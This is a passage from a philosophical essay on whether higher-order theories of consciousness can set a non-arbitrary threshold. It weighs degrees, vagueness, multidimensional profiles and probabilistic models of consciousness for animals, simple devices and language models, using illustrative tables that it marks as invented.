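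Whether a property comes in different amounts and whether it is vague are separate questions, and both bear on the dilemma. In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) observes that people can have more or less money, yet having one cent is sharply different from having none. Life, by contrast, has borderline cases such as viruses, although bacteria and trees seem to be equally alive.

In *The Gradability of 'Conscious'* (2026), Lee and Mankowitz argue that it makes sense to call one creature more phenomenally conscious than another, which some philosophers deny. They classify "conscious" as a minimal-standard adjective, like "bent." One rod can be more bent than another, but any bend makes a rod bent. "Tall" is different, because having some height doesn't make a person tall. If "conscious" works like "bent," a device with the slightest degree of consciousness is conscious, so calling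 it "only a little conscious" would still mean accepting liberalism.

### A little consciousness for simple machines

Shevlin's paper on the specificity problem describes four possible responses to it. According to SelfAwarePatterns, conservatism is the view that a system must have nearly everything a theory describes in humans to count as conscious, while liberalism is the view that fitting the theory in its most general form is enough. On rejectionism, there is no fact to find. On incrementalism, the graded view, animals are conscious to some extent without having everything humans have, and a machine might have some aspects of consciousness too.

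His example against liberalism is a group of computers that keep their clocks in step by exchanging messages. The group shares information globally in a very simple way, but most people dismiss the idea that it is conscious. Such software usually also estimates how far off its own clock may be, so the example works equally well against a liberal higher-order theory. An incrementalist can grant the group a tiny amount of consciousness, or none.

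Lycan took the first course when he still defended inner sense. Georges Rey had objected that ordinary computers already monitor their own states. Lycan answered that consciousness comes in degrees, so a machine with a little inner monitoring would have a little consciousness. The IAI article contains a similar principle, that if one is aware of one's own mental state to any degree, there is something it is like to be in that state.

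Andrew Lee's *Degrees of Consciousness* argues that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory is true, and that most theories imply that it does. Higher-order representations can be more or less detailed, accurate or lasting, but a poorer one need not make a creature less conscious. On Rosenthal's theory, the higher-order thought determines what the experience is like, so a cruder thought should produce a cruder experience. But a crude experience, such as a vague impression of something reddish, can still be fully conscious. Rosenthal's theory therefore implies degrees of consciousness only if we add a claim about how the amount of higher-order representation determines the amount of consciousness.

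The choice of that claim brings the dilemma back. On the invented scale used earlier, the light sensor scored 2, the dog 5 and an adult human 9. The table gives each system's degree of consciousness under five rules, where 1 is the human degree and *r* is the system's score:

| Rule | Light sensor | Dog | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/9 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 1 |
| (r/9)⁴ | 0.002 | 0.095 | 1 |
| (r/9)⁸ | 0.000006 | 0.009 | 1 |
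| 0 up to a score of 3, then (r − 3)/6 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| S-shaped curve centred on 3.5 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 1 |

Under the simplest rule, the light sensor is two fifths as conscious as the dog, which almost nobody will accept. Raising the fraction to a higher power makes the sensor's share negligible, but it also reduces the dog to less than 1% of the human degree. The rule that gives 0 up to a score of 3 has a threshold at 3. The S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−4(r − 3.5))), never reaches 0 and gives the results most people want, but it does so because someone placed its centre between the sensor and the dog. A theorist needs the same justification for a centre of 3.5 as for a threshold of 3.5.

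Evolution is a common reason for favouring degrees, since complex traits usually develop gradually. In *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021), Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that gradualism doesn't require sponges, plants and single cells to have "tiny scraps of consciousness," even if they have simple forms of the traits behind experience. Experience might have developed gradually but late, from sophisticated abilities such as working memory. A higher-order theorist could likewise say that it developed gradually but late from the ability to represent one's own mind, but would still have to say which simple monitors came before that development began.

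### Is a negligible amount harmless?

The best reply for a graded view is that the tiny amounts of consciousness it implies don't count against it. The claim that a five-unit device is not conscious rests on intuition, and intuition can hardly distinguish no consciousness from a few millionths of the human degree. Similarly, the theory of gravity implies that a pebble pulls on the Earth. That sounds odd, but nobody rejects the theory for it, because the pull is far too weak to notice.

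This reply accepts the conclusion of the small-network argument. Doerig and colleagues call such positions panpsychist, meaning that all or most systems are conscious to varying degrees. That label is too strong for higher-order theories because, as SelfAwarePatterns points out, it is hard to find anything like metacognition in protons, rocks or stars. A higher-order theorist who counts every tiny monitoring system as conscious would have to count many machines and perhaps most living things, but not everything. Integrated information theory goes further, and according to Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* it implies that some present AI systems are already at least a little conscious.

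Doerig and colleagues object that we could not determine which tiny systems are conscious, or how conscious they are. Researchers can use masking to compare conscious and unconscious processing in people, but they cannot do this for a network of five units, so any criterion for small networks would be arbitrary.

The comparison with gravity fails here. Newton's law gives the attraction between any two masses, and Henry Cavendish measured it between lead balls in 1798, but nobody can make a similar measurement of the light sensor's consciousness. The rules in the table all put an adult human at 1 and the "ouch" machine, with a score of 0, at or very near 0. Their values for the light sensor differ by a factor of more than 30,000, even without the rule that gives it 0. Human reports might show the shape of the curve near the top, if faint experiences turned out to be less conscious and not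 only less intense, but they couldn't show its shape near the bottom.

The defender can answer that this leaves us ignorant of how conscious the sensor is and gives us no reason to think the theory false. That seems right. But she can no longer call the sensor's degree of consciousness negligible, because that is a claim about how much it has. She also needs to show that the dog's degree is not negligible, which depends on the same curve.

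Small amounts of consciousness might also add up. Under the eighth-power rule, a billion light sensors would together have as much consciousness as about 6,000 people. The defender can deny that amounts in separate subjects add up in any way that matters, but this doesn't help with the many conscious subsystems that a single brain would contain if tiny networks were conscious. The question of how such subsystems could make up one subject is known as the combination problem.

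### Borderline cases

A theorist who rejects degrees can still say that the boundary of consciousness is vague, with some borderline cases. Schwitzgebel argues for this view by eliminating three alternatives: that nothing is conscious, that everything is, and that there is a sharp line between conscious and nonconscious systems. He finds the first two highly counterintuitive. Against a sharp line, he argues that nearly every naturalistic theory makes consciousness depend on something that varies by degrees, including self-representation and "higher-order" processes. Baldness similarly depends on the number and thickness of a person's hairs, and there is no exact number at which it begins.

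If consciousness appeared suddenly, as ice does when water cools, researchers could look for the point at which many abilities change together and use it as a principled threshold. Schwitzgebel thinks the evidence is against this kind of sudden change. Falling asleep and going under anaesthesia involve several changes that do not always happen at once, and animals' abilities form roughly a continuum. If consciousness appeared suddenly while nothing else changed much, it would make hardly any difference to what a creature does.

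The line might instead separate no consciousness from a minute amount, just as a single cent separates having money from having none. Schwitzgebel asks which animal could have so little. A lizard has complex vision, so if it sees consciously at all, it presumably experiences more than a single grey dot. On theories based on self-representation, a minimally conscious creature would have only one very simple representation, such as "I exist." He suggests looking for such minimal consciousness in the simplest systems. The five-unit device, with its one crude signal, is a much better candidate than any lizard, so a higher-order theorist who follows this suggestion will end up with a liberal theory.

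Many philosophers find borderline consciousness inconceivable. When we try to imagine a snail that is neither clearly conscious nor clearly not, we imagine either a faint experience or none, and a faint experience is still an experience. Schwitzgebel replies that the task is impossible because we would have to imagine what it is like to be in a state that isn't determinately like anything. Our failure doesn't show that borderline consciousness is impossible, just as a schoolchild's failure to picture 3*i* sheep doesn't show that imaginary numbers don't exist.

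Michael Antony has a more careful version of the objection. He argues that to understand a vague concept, such as baldness, we must be able to conceive of a series of cases that runs gradually from one side to the other. A higher-order theorist can offer a series of animals with richer and richer representations of their own minds. Antony would not accept this series, because it assumes a higher-order theory and our concept of consciousness is neutral between theories. Schwitzgebel concedes that our grasp of the concept may be incomplete. People in the year 1500 could talk successfully about gold with a poor idea of what it was, and they might have thought there was a continuous range of cases between gold and lead.

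In 2021 Michael Tye argued that consciousness must be vague if it depends on the brain's organisation, but also that it can't be vague, because we can't conceive of borderline cases. His solution is that all matter has a sharp property, which he calls consciousness*, and that consciousness arises when matter with this property has the right organisation. This does little to resolve the liberalism–chauvinism dilemma. It can still be indeterminate whether an animal has the right organisation, so a theorist would still have to say how much higher-order representation that organisation includes.

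If Schwitzgebel is right, vagueness makes the dilemma somewhat less serious for higher-order theories. One hair more or less makes no difference to whether someone is bald, but that is no reason to reject the concept of baldness. Likewise, we shouldn't reject a higher-order theory merely because a setting of 4 is no better than a setting of 4.1. On the invented scale, the theorist might say that systems scoring 2 or less are unconscious, those scoring 5 or more are conscious, and the fish that scores 4 is a borderline case.

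But she now has two edges to place, even if each is blurred. If the borderline region runs from 2.5 to 3.5, the fish is clearly conscious, and if it runs from 4.5 to 5, the fish is clearly not. Vagueness also doesn't guarantee the right verdict on the dog. Schwitzgebel himself says that if consciousness takes sophisticated self-representation, social mammals and birds might be only borderline conscious. Someone who is sure that a dog with a broken leg is in pain will object to that almost as strongly as to the claim that the dog feels nothing. And if some clearly unconscious program scores higher than the dog, as the short program did on the scale of complex syntax, no placement of the borderline region can make the dog conscious and the program unconscious.

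### Profiles instead of a scale

The example of the program and the dog assumes that we can compare them on one scale. In 2016, Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued against that assumption for human beings. They argued that the states doctors often call levels of consciousness, from coma to full wakefulness, differ in several respects, including how wide a range of things a person can be conscious of and how well she can use them in thought and action. A dream may be vivid while the dreamer has little control, so there may be no answer to whether dreaming is a higher or lower level than drowsiness.

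Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton extended this approach to animals in 2020. Walter Veit's chapter *The Explanandum* describes their five dimensions and the experiments they suggest for each:

| Dimension | What varies | One way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | How much detail the senses provide | Can the animal learn to respond to very slight differences? |
| Evaluative richness | How finely the animal feels things as good or bad | Does it weigh different needs against each other? |
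| Unity | How far experiences at one time fit together | Does something it learned with one half of its visual field carry over to the other half? |
| Temporality | How far experiences at different times fit together | Does it remember what happened, where and when? |
| Selfhood | How far it is aware of itself as distinct from the world and from others | Does it recognise a mark in a mirror as a mark on its own body? |

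A multidimensional account gives each species a profile instead of a single rank. Birch and his colleagues drew some conjectural profiles that score vision and touch separately for perceptual richness, because an animal can be strong in one and weak in the other. Veit expects other dimensions to divide further. In a 2019 experiment, small fish called cleaner wrasse tried to scrape off a coloured mark that they could see only in a mirror, but did not try when the mark was transparent or the mirror was absent. Macaques can use a mirror to find hidden objects. The primatologist Frans de Waal concludes that animals show many grades of self-awareness, and that a single pass-or-fail test hides most of them.

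Selfhood is the dimension closest to higher-order representation, but Birch and his colleagues use it to describe how consciousness varies, whereas a higher-order theorist treats some representation of one's own mind as a condition of having any consciousness. We can't tell from an animal's profile which view is right. An animal with rich perception and very little selfhood might have vivid experiences with hardly any sense of whose they are, or no experiences at all.

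In 2023, Leonard Dung and Albert Newen explicitly separated the question of which species are conscious from the question of how experience differs between conscious species. They describe a creature's experience along ten dimensions, but to decide whether it has any experience, they look for strong and weak indicators of consciousness. So they still need a view about which abilities show that a creature is conscious.

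### A device, a jay and a language model

For a higher-order theorist, the useful dimensions would be aspects of higher-order representation itself. Suppose that there are three: how accurately a system monitors its own states, how rich its concepts of mental states are, and how much its monitoring influences its beliefs. These scores out of 10 are invented:

| System | Monitoring accuracy | Concepts | Influence on belief |
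|---|---|---|---|
| Small device | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Scrub jay | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Language model | 4 | 8 | 3 |

The device does one simple job and rates its own answers almost perfectly. The jay changes its mind readily but has few concepts of mental states. The language model can reason about seeing and knowing, but it judges itself unreliably and may have no beliefs for those judgments to guide.

No system scores at least as high as another on all three dimensions, so the scores alone don't rank any two of them. We can force a ranking by averaging the scores, but then we have to decide how much each dimension counts:

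| Weights for accuracy, concepts and belief | Device | Jay | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 7.3 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 1.7 | 7.1 | 3.6 |

Each system ranks first under one of the unequal weightings. With equal weights, the jay and the language model tie, and the slightest change in the weights would put one of them ahead.

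Using several dimensions weakens the strong version of the dilemma. Assuming that scoring higher on a dimension never makes a system less conscious, the critic now needs a clearly unconscious system that scores at least as high as some clearly conscious one on *every* dimension. If such a pair exists, any rule that includes the conscious system must include the unconscious one too. If no such pair exists, at least one rule classifies all the clear cases correctly, namely that a system is conscious if it scores at least as high on every dimension as some clearly conscious creature. So the short program that outscored the dog on syntax no longer refutes the theory, unless it also matches the dog on every other dimension.

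### Which profiles count as conscious?

A theorist still needs a rule that says which profiles are conscious, and there are now many more rules to choose from. To see how they differ, add a bee with invented scores of 6 for accuracy, 1 for concepts and 6 for belief:

| Rule | Device | Jay | Language model | Bee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4 for accuracy, 1 for concepts and 5 for belief | No | Yes | No | Yes |
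| At least the jay's score on every dimension | No | Yes | No | No |
| At least 8 on any one dimension | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Close to the human profile | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The first two rules classify the device, the jay and the language model the same way but differ on the bee. This is the weak version of the dilemma, in which too many settings fit the clear cases. Adding dimensions makes it worse. The rule that requires a high score on just one dimension, no matter which, is the most liberal about machines.

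We could instead base the cut-off on closeness to humans, which sounds less arbitrary because humans are the case we know best. Suppose that an adult human scores 7, 9 and 9, and that we measure the straight-line distance between profiles. The language model is then 6.8 from the human, the jay 7.3, the bee 8.6 and the device 12.2, so any cut-off that includes the jay also includes the language model. Other ways of measuring distance would give other results. In *The Negative Semantic Argument*, on The Brains Blog, Carruthers criticises a similar proposal for global workspace theory, on which a certain degree of resemblance to the human workspace is enough for consciousness. He thinks we would be stipulating this, not discovering it, because nothing in how we pick out our own experiences fixes the boundary.

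Birch is more hopeful. In *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness*, he says that research might link consciousness to a core broadcasting mechanism that a wide range of animals definitely share, and that it might also lead us to reconsider the view that phenomenal consciousness does not come in degrees. If researchers found a core higher-order mechanism, a theorist would have a reason to prefer some profiles to others. She could require the mechanism for consciousness and treat the remaining dimensions as differences in what conscious life is like.

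According to SelfAwarePatterns, Shevlin would first use behaviour to pick out candidates and then check whether their nervous systems contain the structures that theories of consciousness predict. His example is the lancelet, a simple sea animal that most people do not consider conscious. If it unexpectedly showed some signs of consciousness, researchers would examine its nervous system more closely. To apply a higher-order theory, they would have to know what to look for. A lancelet might well have a circuit that monitors another circuit, and its profile would record how accurate the monitoring was and what it influenced, but not whether that was enough for consciousness.

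## Can probabilities replace a threshold?

A theorist who doesn't know whether a self-monitoring circuit would make the lancelet conscious can still estimate how likely that is. If she spreads her confidence over several possible thresholds, she can say that the lancelet is probably unconscious and the scrub jay probably conscious without committing to any one of them.

### Several readings of one theory

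In 2024, the philosopher C. R. de Weerd proposed a method of this kind for applying a theory of consciousness to animals and machines. The theorist writes down several versions of her theory, ranging from one that keeps every detail of the human mechanism to one that keeps almost none. She turns each version into a marker, a feature to look for in other systems. A marker gets less weight the more of the human mechanism it leaves out, because the missing details may matter.

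De Weerd illustrates this with global workspace theory. Assuming the theory is true, de Weerd suggests a probability of 0.9 that a system is conscious if it shares information among perception, memory, planning, reasoning and everything else that the human workspace serves, and 0.2 if it has only a simple structure of neurons that passes information around.

De Weerd offers this as an answer to Birch's dilemma of demandingness and Shevlin's specificity problem. De Weerd thinks both problems depend on the assumption that a theorist must choose one reading and use it to give yes-or-no verdicts. De Weerd can use Birch's point that less demanding conditions have weaker evidence behind them to explain why one probability is 0.2 and another is 0.9. De Weerd objects that the liberal and conservative responses Shevlin discussed each pick a level of detail that nothing in the theory requires.

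This is a good answer to the charge that theories have no implications for animals, since theorists with weak evidence can still draw conclusions with low confidence. But someone still has to choose the 0.2, and De Weerd thinks no algorithm can fully determine such numbers and leaves them to experts.

The method also has to deal with missing markers. In 2016, Brian Key argued that fish feel no pain because they lack the brain structures involved in human pain, and many commentators replied that fish might use different structures. If finding a marker would raise the probability of consciousness, not finding it must lower the probability at least slightly, although some people conclude that it should leave our confidence unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of conscious creatures and 0.1% of unconscious ones have a certain structure. Finding it multiplies the odds of consciousness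 by 100, and not finding it multiplies them by 0.9/0.999, or about 0.90. So Key's critics can accept that a missing structure is evidence against consciousness, because that evidence can be very weak.

### A higher-order example

Suppose that a higher-order theory is true and that there are three candidate settings. The low setting requires only that one state register another, the middle one requires monitoring that guides belief, and the high one requires human-like thoughts about one's own mind. The five-unit device meets only the low setting. A certain animal meets the low and middle settings, and an adult human meets all three. The probability that a system is conscious is then the total credence in the settings it meets:

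| | Low | Middle | High | Device | Animal | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First theorist's credences | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Second theorist's credences | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |

Neither theorist is liberal or chauvinist in Block's sense, because neither says that the device is conscious or that the animal is not. But a critic can make similar accusations about their credences, saying that an even chance of consciousness is absurdly high for five units, and so is a 30% chance of feeling nothing for a monkey. The theorists can change their credences in response, but then they are arguing about weights instead of thresholds.

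Probabilities still help somewhat, because the two theorists disagree less than they would if each had to choose one setting. Their probabilities for the animal differ by only 0.1, and if both give the middle setting some credence, they must agree that the animal is more likely to be conscious than the device. The animal meets every setting that the device meets, so no choice of credences can make the device more likely to be conscious than the animal.

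For the same reason, probabilities don't help against the strong version of the dilemma. If the short program scores higher than the dog, every choice of credences makes the program at least as likely to be conscious as the dog. Spreading credence over several settings helps only with the weak version, in which too many settings fit the clear cases.

When systems meet different requirements, even their ranking depends on the credences, just as it depended on the weights given to different dimensions. If only the rat met the belief requirement and only the language model met the concept requirement, the one that met the requirement with more credence would rank higher.

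The figures in the table are conditional on a higher-order theory being true. Suppose someone assigns this a probability of only 0.25 and thinks that the other theories together imply 0.6 for the animal and 0.05 for the device. With the first theorist's credences, the animal gets 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.625, and the device gets about 0.09. With the second theorist's, they get 0.65 and about 0.16. Switching from the first theorist's credences to the second's now makes little difference for the animal but nearly doubles the figure for the device.

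### The Digital Consciousness Model

The most elaborate attempt to combine theories in this way comes from a group led by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 "stances" on consciousness. Some are scientific theories, including higher-order thought theory and global workspace theory. Others are informal, such as the view that a system is likely to be conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person.

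The model has three main layers. The bottom layer has 206 indicators, which are fairly specific properties such as being made of carbon-based molecules or solving certain visual puzzles. These are evidence for 20 general features, such as attention, intelligence and self-modelling. The features are evidence for consciousness, and how strongly they support it depends on the stance.

The researchers chose two values for each feature they used as evidence. *Support* is how much more common the feature is in conscious systems than in unconscious ones, and *demandingness* is how rare it is in unconscious ones. Under the higher-order stance, self-modelling gets the highest value for both. Having it multiplies the odds of consciousness by about 45, and lacking it reduces them to about a tenth.

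Every system starts with a probability of 1/6, which Shiller and colleagues chose mainly because it makes differences between systems easy to see. Sixteen experts estimated how likely it was that language models from 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, had each indicator, though ten answered only some of the questions. Two experts did the same for chickens. The researchers supplied their own answers for humans and for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picked out keywords and replied with scripted questions. They then ran their model many times, randomly setting each indicator to present or absent according to these estimates. Another 13 experts rated how plausible the stances are.

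| System | Median probability, equal weights | Median probability, weighted by plausibility | Factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | 0.85 | 28.33 |
| Chickens | 0.47 | 0.49 | 4.6 |
| Language models from 2024 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| ELIZA | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.05 |

Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious, because the figure depends on the starting probability. If chickens started at 1/2 instead of 1/6, the same factor of 4.6 would raise their probability of being conscious to about 0.82. The researchers are more confident in the order of the four systems and in whether the evidence counts for or against each one, which hardly changed when they tried other starting probabilities.

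Under individual stances, the chicken's probability ranged from 0.2 on higher-order theory to 0.82 on a stance that emphasises control of a body. A rise from 1/6 to 0.2 multiplies the odds by only 1.25, so the experts' answers provided almost no evidence on the higher-order stance. Shiller and colleagues explain the low overall figure partly by the fact that some higher-order theorists deny that most animals can represent their own minds. They cite early papers by Carruthers and Gennaro. Carruthers has since given up his theory, and Gennaro later argued that higher-order theory does not exclude most animals.

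The higher-order stance can't explain much of the low figure by itself, and the low starting probability matters far more. If the overall result behaves like an ordinary average, removing the higher-order stance would raise it only from 0.47 to about 0.49.

Shiller and colleagues also say that each stance could demand more or less of each feature. They took a "middle-of-the-road approach" and recognise that some readers will think its figures for chickens are too low. They could add stricter and looser versions later, but for now the model gives each theory a single setting, whereas de Weerd would keep several.

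The model has many hidden thresholds. It treats each feature as either present or absent, and "present" means present to a sufficient degree. An expert who estimates whether a chicken represents itself has to decide how much self-representation is enough. Two experts who agree about everything chickens can do might therefore give different answers.

The higher-order stance is also more lenient than the theory it represents. On the transitivity principle, a system that never represents its own states has no conscious states. Suppose a system definitely lacks a self-model but definitely has the stance's other five features, which include learning, attention and recurrent processing. With the model's average values, those five features together multiply the odds of consciousness by about 8 and the missing self-model divides them by about 9, so the system's probability of being conscious falls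 only from 0.167 to about 0.155. Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that this happens because the model treats each feature as independent evidence even when a theory requires several features together.

They suggest that someone confident that birds are conscious could give little or no weight to stances that deny it. This is reasonable for assessing machines, since it uses chickens as a clear case of consciousness. But the model's result for chickens would then be no evidence about chickens, because it would depend partly on that person's existing belief about birds.

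*The Economist* used an updated and calibrated version of the model in an August 2026 article, which *Mint* also published as *The search for consciousness inside LLMs*.

### Clusters of abilities

Birch recommends a "theory-light" approach, which assumes only that perceiving something consciously makes a group of abilities easier to use on it than perceiving it unconsciously does. He calls this assumption the facilitation hypothesis and thinks it is compatible with all the popular theories, including higher-order ones. But it rules out the view that conscious perception makes no difference to thinking.

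Birch suggests starting with three abilities: trace conditioning, the rapid relearning that people showed in the arrowhead experiment, and learning to link stimuli from different senses, such as a smell and a sound. The evidence that consciousness helps with the third is mixed. Finding only one of these abilities in an animal would be weak evidence of consciousness, because a critic could say that the animal managed it without consciousness. A larger and more varied cluster would be stronger evidence.

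Birch then proposes masking experiments on animals. Suppose that masking a tone stops bees from learning to link it to a reward that follows after a gap, but doesn't stop the simpler learning that occurs when the tone and reward overlap. Researchers could test whether the same masking also stops the other two abilities. If all three appeared and disappeared together, as Birch expects them to do in people, he thinks consciousness would be the best explanation. The case would be stronger if the abilities had also evolved together in different groups of animals.

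Birch never claims that the cluster is sufficient for consciousness, so he does not need a threshold. But his masking test faces Rosenthal's objection that masked signals are also weaker. A machine could be able to do simple learning when a signal is stronger than 1 and to use the three more demanding abilities only when the signal is stronger than 2. A mask that reduces the signal from 3 to 1.5 would switch off all three abilities and leave simple learning intact, which is the pattern Birch wants to find.

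Another test deals with part of this problem. *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, by Negro and Mudrik, describes an experimental design that Ben-Haim and colleagues published in 2021 for rhesus monkeys. A cue signals that the reward will appear somewhere else. A consciously seen cue should speed up the response, because the animal can learn the rule. An unconsciously seen cue should slow it, presumably because it draws attention to the wrong place. A weaker signal alone might reduce the benefit, but we would not expect it to slow the response. Even so, an engineer could reproduce the reversal with a reflex that turns towards any signal above 1 and a learned rule that overrides the reflex above 2.

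Birch's appeal to evolution better distinguishes animals from such machines. If trace conditioning and learning across the senses evolved together repeatedly, something probably links them. But engineers can give a machine any combination of abilities, so finding the whole cluster in a machine may show only that they chose to include it.

### Letting tests and theories correct each other

Shevlin calls his method of starting from behaviour the "modest theoretical approach." Researchers use Birch's kind of evidence to adjust theories, and theories to reassess that evidence. They first identify stronger and weaker candidates for consciousness, then ask whether they can coherently spell out a theory so that it includes the stronger ones and excludes the weaker. If a creature behaves like a strong candidate but completely lacks the mechanism that a good theory requires, they may instead decide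 that the behaviour is a poor guide to consciousness.

Shevlin hopes that this will identify the right level of detail for a theory. De Weerd would use it to adjust the weights of several levels at once, and compares the process to Hasok Chang's account of how scientists learned to measure temperature. They had no perfect thermometer to test their theories and no finished theory to test their thermometers, so they used each to improve the other.

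We can see how this might work by starting from the first theorist's credences. Suppose that the animal shows Birch's whole cluster of abilities, and that this is four times as likely if it is conscious as if it is not. Suppose also that we are certain that the five-unit device is unconscious. These assumptions change the credences as follows:

| What we learn | Low | Middle | High | Device | Animal |
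|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| The device is unconscious | 0 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.63 |
| The animal shows the cluster | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.87 |

Ruling out consciousness in the device makes the animal less likely to be conscious, because part of the animal's 0.70 came from the low setting. Evidence that the animal is conscious makes the device more likely to be conscious too, because it counts against the high setting. So a theorist who revises her view of one system must also revise her view of the other, just as she had to consider both when moving a threshold past either one. If she has both pieces of evidence, most of her credence moves to the middle setting.

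But the weak version of the dilemma remains. If the middle setting consists of ten settings that give the same results for the device and the animal but different results for bees, this evidence cannot settle how likely bees are to be conscious.

### Checking the weights

Negro and Mudrik ask how anyone could validate a test for consciousness in cases like the bee. If a test classified label-makers as conscious and cats as unconscious, we would throw it out. But if a houseplant passed several good tests, we would have to decide whether to believe or reject the tests. Liz Irvine faced a similar choice in 2020 over a test of whether animals will tolerate something unpleasant, such as heat, to get better food. She cited evidence that the worm *C. elegans* passes, and concluded that the test is invalid because the worm is too simple to be conscious. Negro and Mudrik point out that this reasoning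 is circular if the test is meant to show which animals are conscious.

They allow intuitions only about cases that are beyond reasonable doubt, such as healthy adults and shoes. To go further, they consider an approach that treats consciousness as a natural kind, a real grouping in nature like gold. Gold's atomic number explains why it is yellow and easy to shape, so we can use those properties to find more of it. Similarly, if consciousness explains why certain properties occur together, researchers could proceed as follows:

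1. Run several tests on people who are clearly conscious, and on people who are clearly not, such as patients under anaesthesia.
2. See which tests agree with one another.
3. Run the same tests on a less clear group, such as patients who are unresponsive after a brain injury.
4. Give more weight to tests that still agree, revise the list of properties, and move on to a group that is less clear still.

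Doctors can send a magnetic pulse into a patient's brain and measure how complex the brain's response is. Negro and Mudrik say that this test is outstandingly good at predicting which patients will recover consciousness, so even people who reject the theory behind it can rely on it. The predictions can be checked because some patients later wake up and talk. Bees can't tell us whether they are conscious, so extending the results to them requires a further argument.

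Agreement between tests is strong evidence only if the tests are independent. Shiller and colleagues recall Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Trace conditioning and rapid relearning might agree in bees simply because both need a good memory. Tests that agree in people might also disagree in insects, and researchers would then have to decide which ones to trust. Ian Phillips suggested that consciousness might be more like wittiness than like gold, in which case there may be no cluster for the tests to converge on.

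Negro and Mudrik recommend extending results to very different systems with the kind of reasoning that helped scientists understand sound. Sound shares a pattern of properties with water waves, and in water the wave explains the pattern, which suggests that sound is a wave too. Likewise, if we know that a pattern of properties has an explanatory link to consciousness in people, we could attribute consciousness to a creature that shares the pattern. A higher-order theorist could say that self-representation supplies the link. But Negro and Mudrik leave open how close the match has to be, so she still faces the original question of how much self-representation is enough.

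The Digital Consciousness Model has the same difficulty. Statisticians normally check a model by comparing its predictions with cases they have held back, but nobody can observe whether a chicken or a chatbot is conscious. Shiller and colleagues check that the results look sensible for humans, chickens and ELIZA, and that the systems' ranking stays stable when the starting probabilities change. These checks can reveal a badly built model, but they can't help us choose between two models that both put humans far above ELIZA and disagree about present language models.

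Negro and Mudrik expect that the best method will combine many tests, weighted differently for different kinds of system, into a single probability. They accept that this would be imperfect, but think it is better than deciding about patients, animals and AI with no evidence. For such decisions, a range of probabilities from several reasonable sets of weights would be more informative than one number. With the two sets of credences used above, the animal's probability ranges from 0.7 to 0.8, which is narrow enough to act on, while the device's ranges from 0.2 to 0.5.

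## Could one horn be correct, or the line have no exact place?

The judgment that 0.2 is too high a probability of consciousness for a five-unit device rests on intuition, as does the judgment that 0.7 is too low for a monkey. The dilemma depends on treating such intuitions as data that a theory has to fit. If they are poor data, a higher-order theorist could accept one horn and say that simple machines are conscious, or that most animals are not. If nothing makes the intuitions true or false, there may be no line between conscious and non-conscious systems to find.

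### How much are the intuitions worth?

In a 2020 paper about garden snails, Eric Schwitzgebel argued that three answers to the question of whether snails have experiences are plausible: yes, no, and that the question has no yes-or-no answer. He thinks theories of consciousness don't help, because they rest on introspection and reports from a single species. Views about machines vary as widely. According to *AI and Consciousness*, 25% of the 582 AI researchers in a 2024 survey expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100, while Block, Peter Godfrey-Smith and the neuroscientist Anil Seth think it is far off, if it is possible at all.

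A theorist can therefore ignore complaints about her verdict on snails. But the dilemma needs only clear cases, and people disagree less about whether a light sensor or a dog is conscious. To discount their judgments about these cases, she has to argue that the judgments are unreliable.

She could ask whether we would react differently if the facts were different. The five-unit device has no face and never cries out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would call it unconscious 99% of the time if it were unconscious and 98% if it had a faint experience. Their verdict multiplies the odds that it is unconscious by only 99/98, or about 1.01. The verdict on the dog is hardly better evidence if we would respond to its howls in much the same way whether or not it felt anything.

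This argument would also undermine our confidence that other people feel pain, because we would respond to a person's cries in the same way if she felt nothing. That confidence must rest on more than our reaction to them, presumably on how closely they resemble us. A dog resembles us too, in its nervous system, its ancestry and the way painkillers change its behaviour. The intuition that the device has no experience has less support. We know of no experience in anything so simple, but we would not expect to know of it if it existed. So the intuition about the dog is better evidence than the intuition about the device, and chauvinism is the harder horn to accept.

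Ludwig (2025), in *Against the Search for a General Theory of Consciousness*, uses verdicts of this kind to test theories. If a theory requires something like the adult human prefrontal cortex, its defenders must deny that a badly hurt infant feels pain when it wails, or that a dog feels anything like joy when it runs in circles because its owner has come home. Ludwig calls such explanations "neo-Cartesian," after Descartes's view of animals.

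Ludwig still allows that higher-order representation might be a reliable sign of consciousness in some creatures without being present in every conscious creature. This would remove the chauvinist horn, since a dog with no higher-order states might be conscious in some other way. But a theorist who accepted it would have to give up the transitivity principle, according to which a state is never conscious if its owner is in no way aware of it.

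Ludwig also cites Block's argument that infants consciously see colours without any higher-order representation of their seeing. Part of the evidence is that infants habituate to colours, responding less to one they have seen repeatedly. A higher-order theorist can reply that habituation is weak evidence of experience, since even a plant can habituate. The sensitive plant folds its leaves when disturbed, but stops folding them after being dropped repeatedly without harm.

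### Granting consciousness to simple monitors

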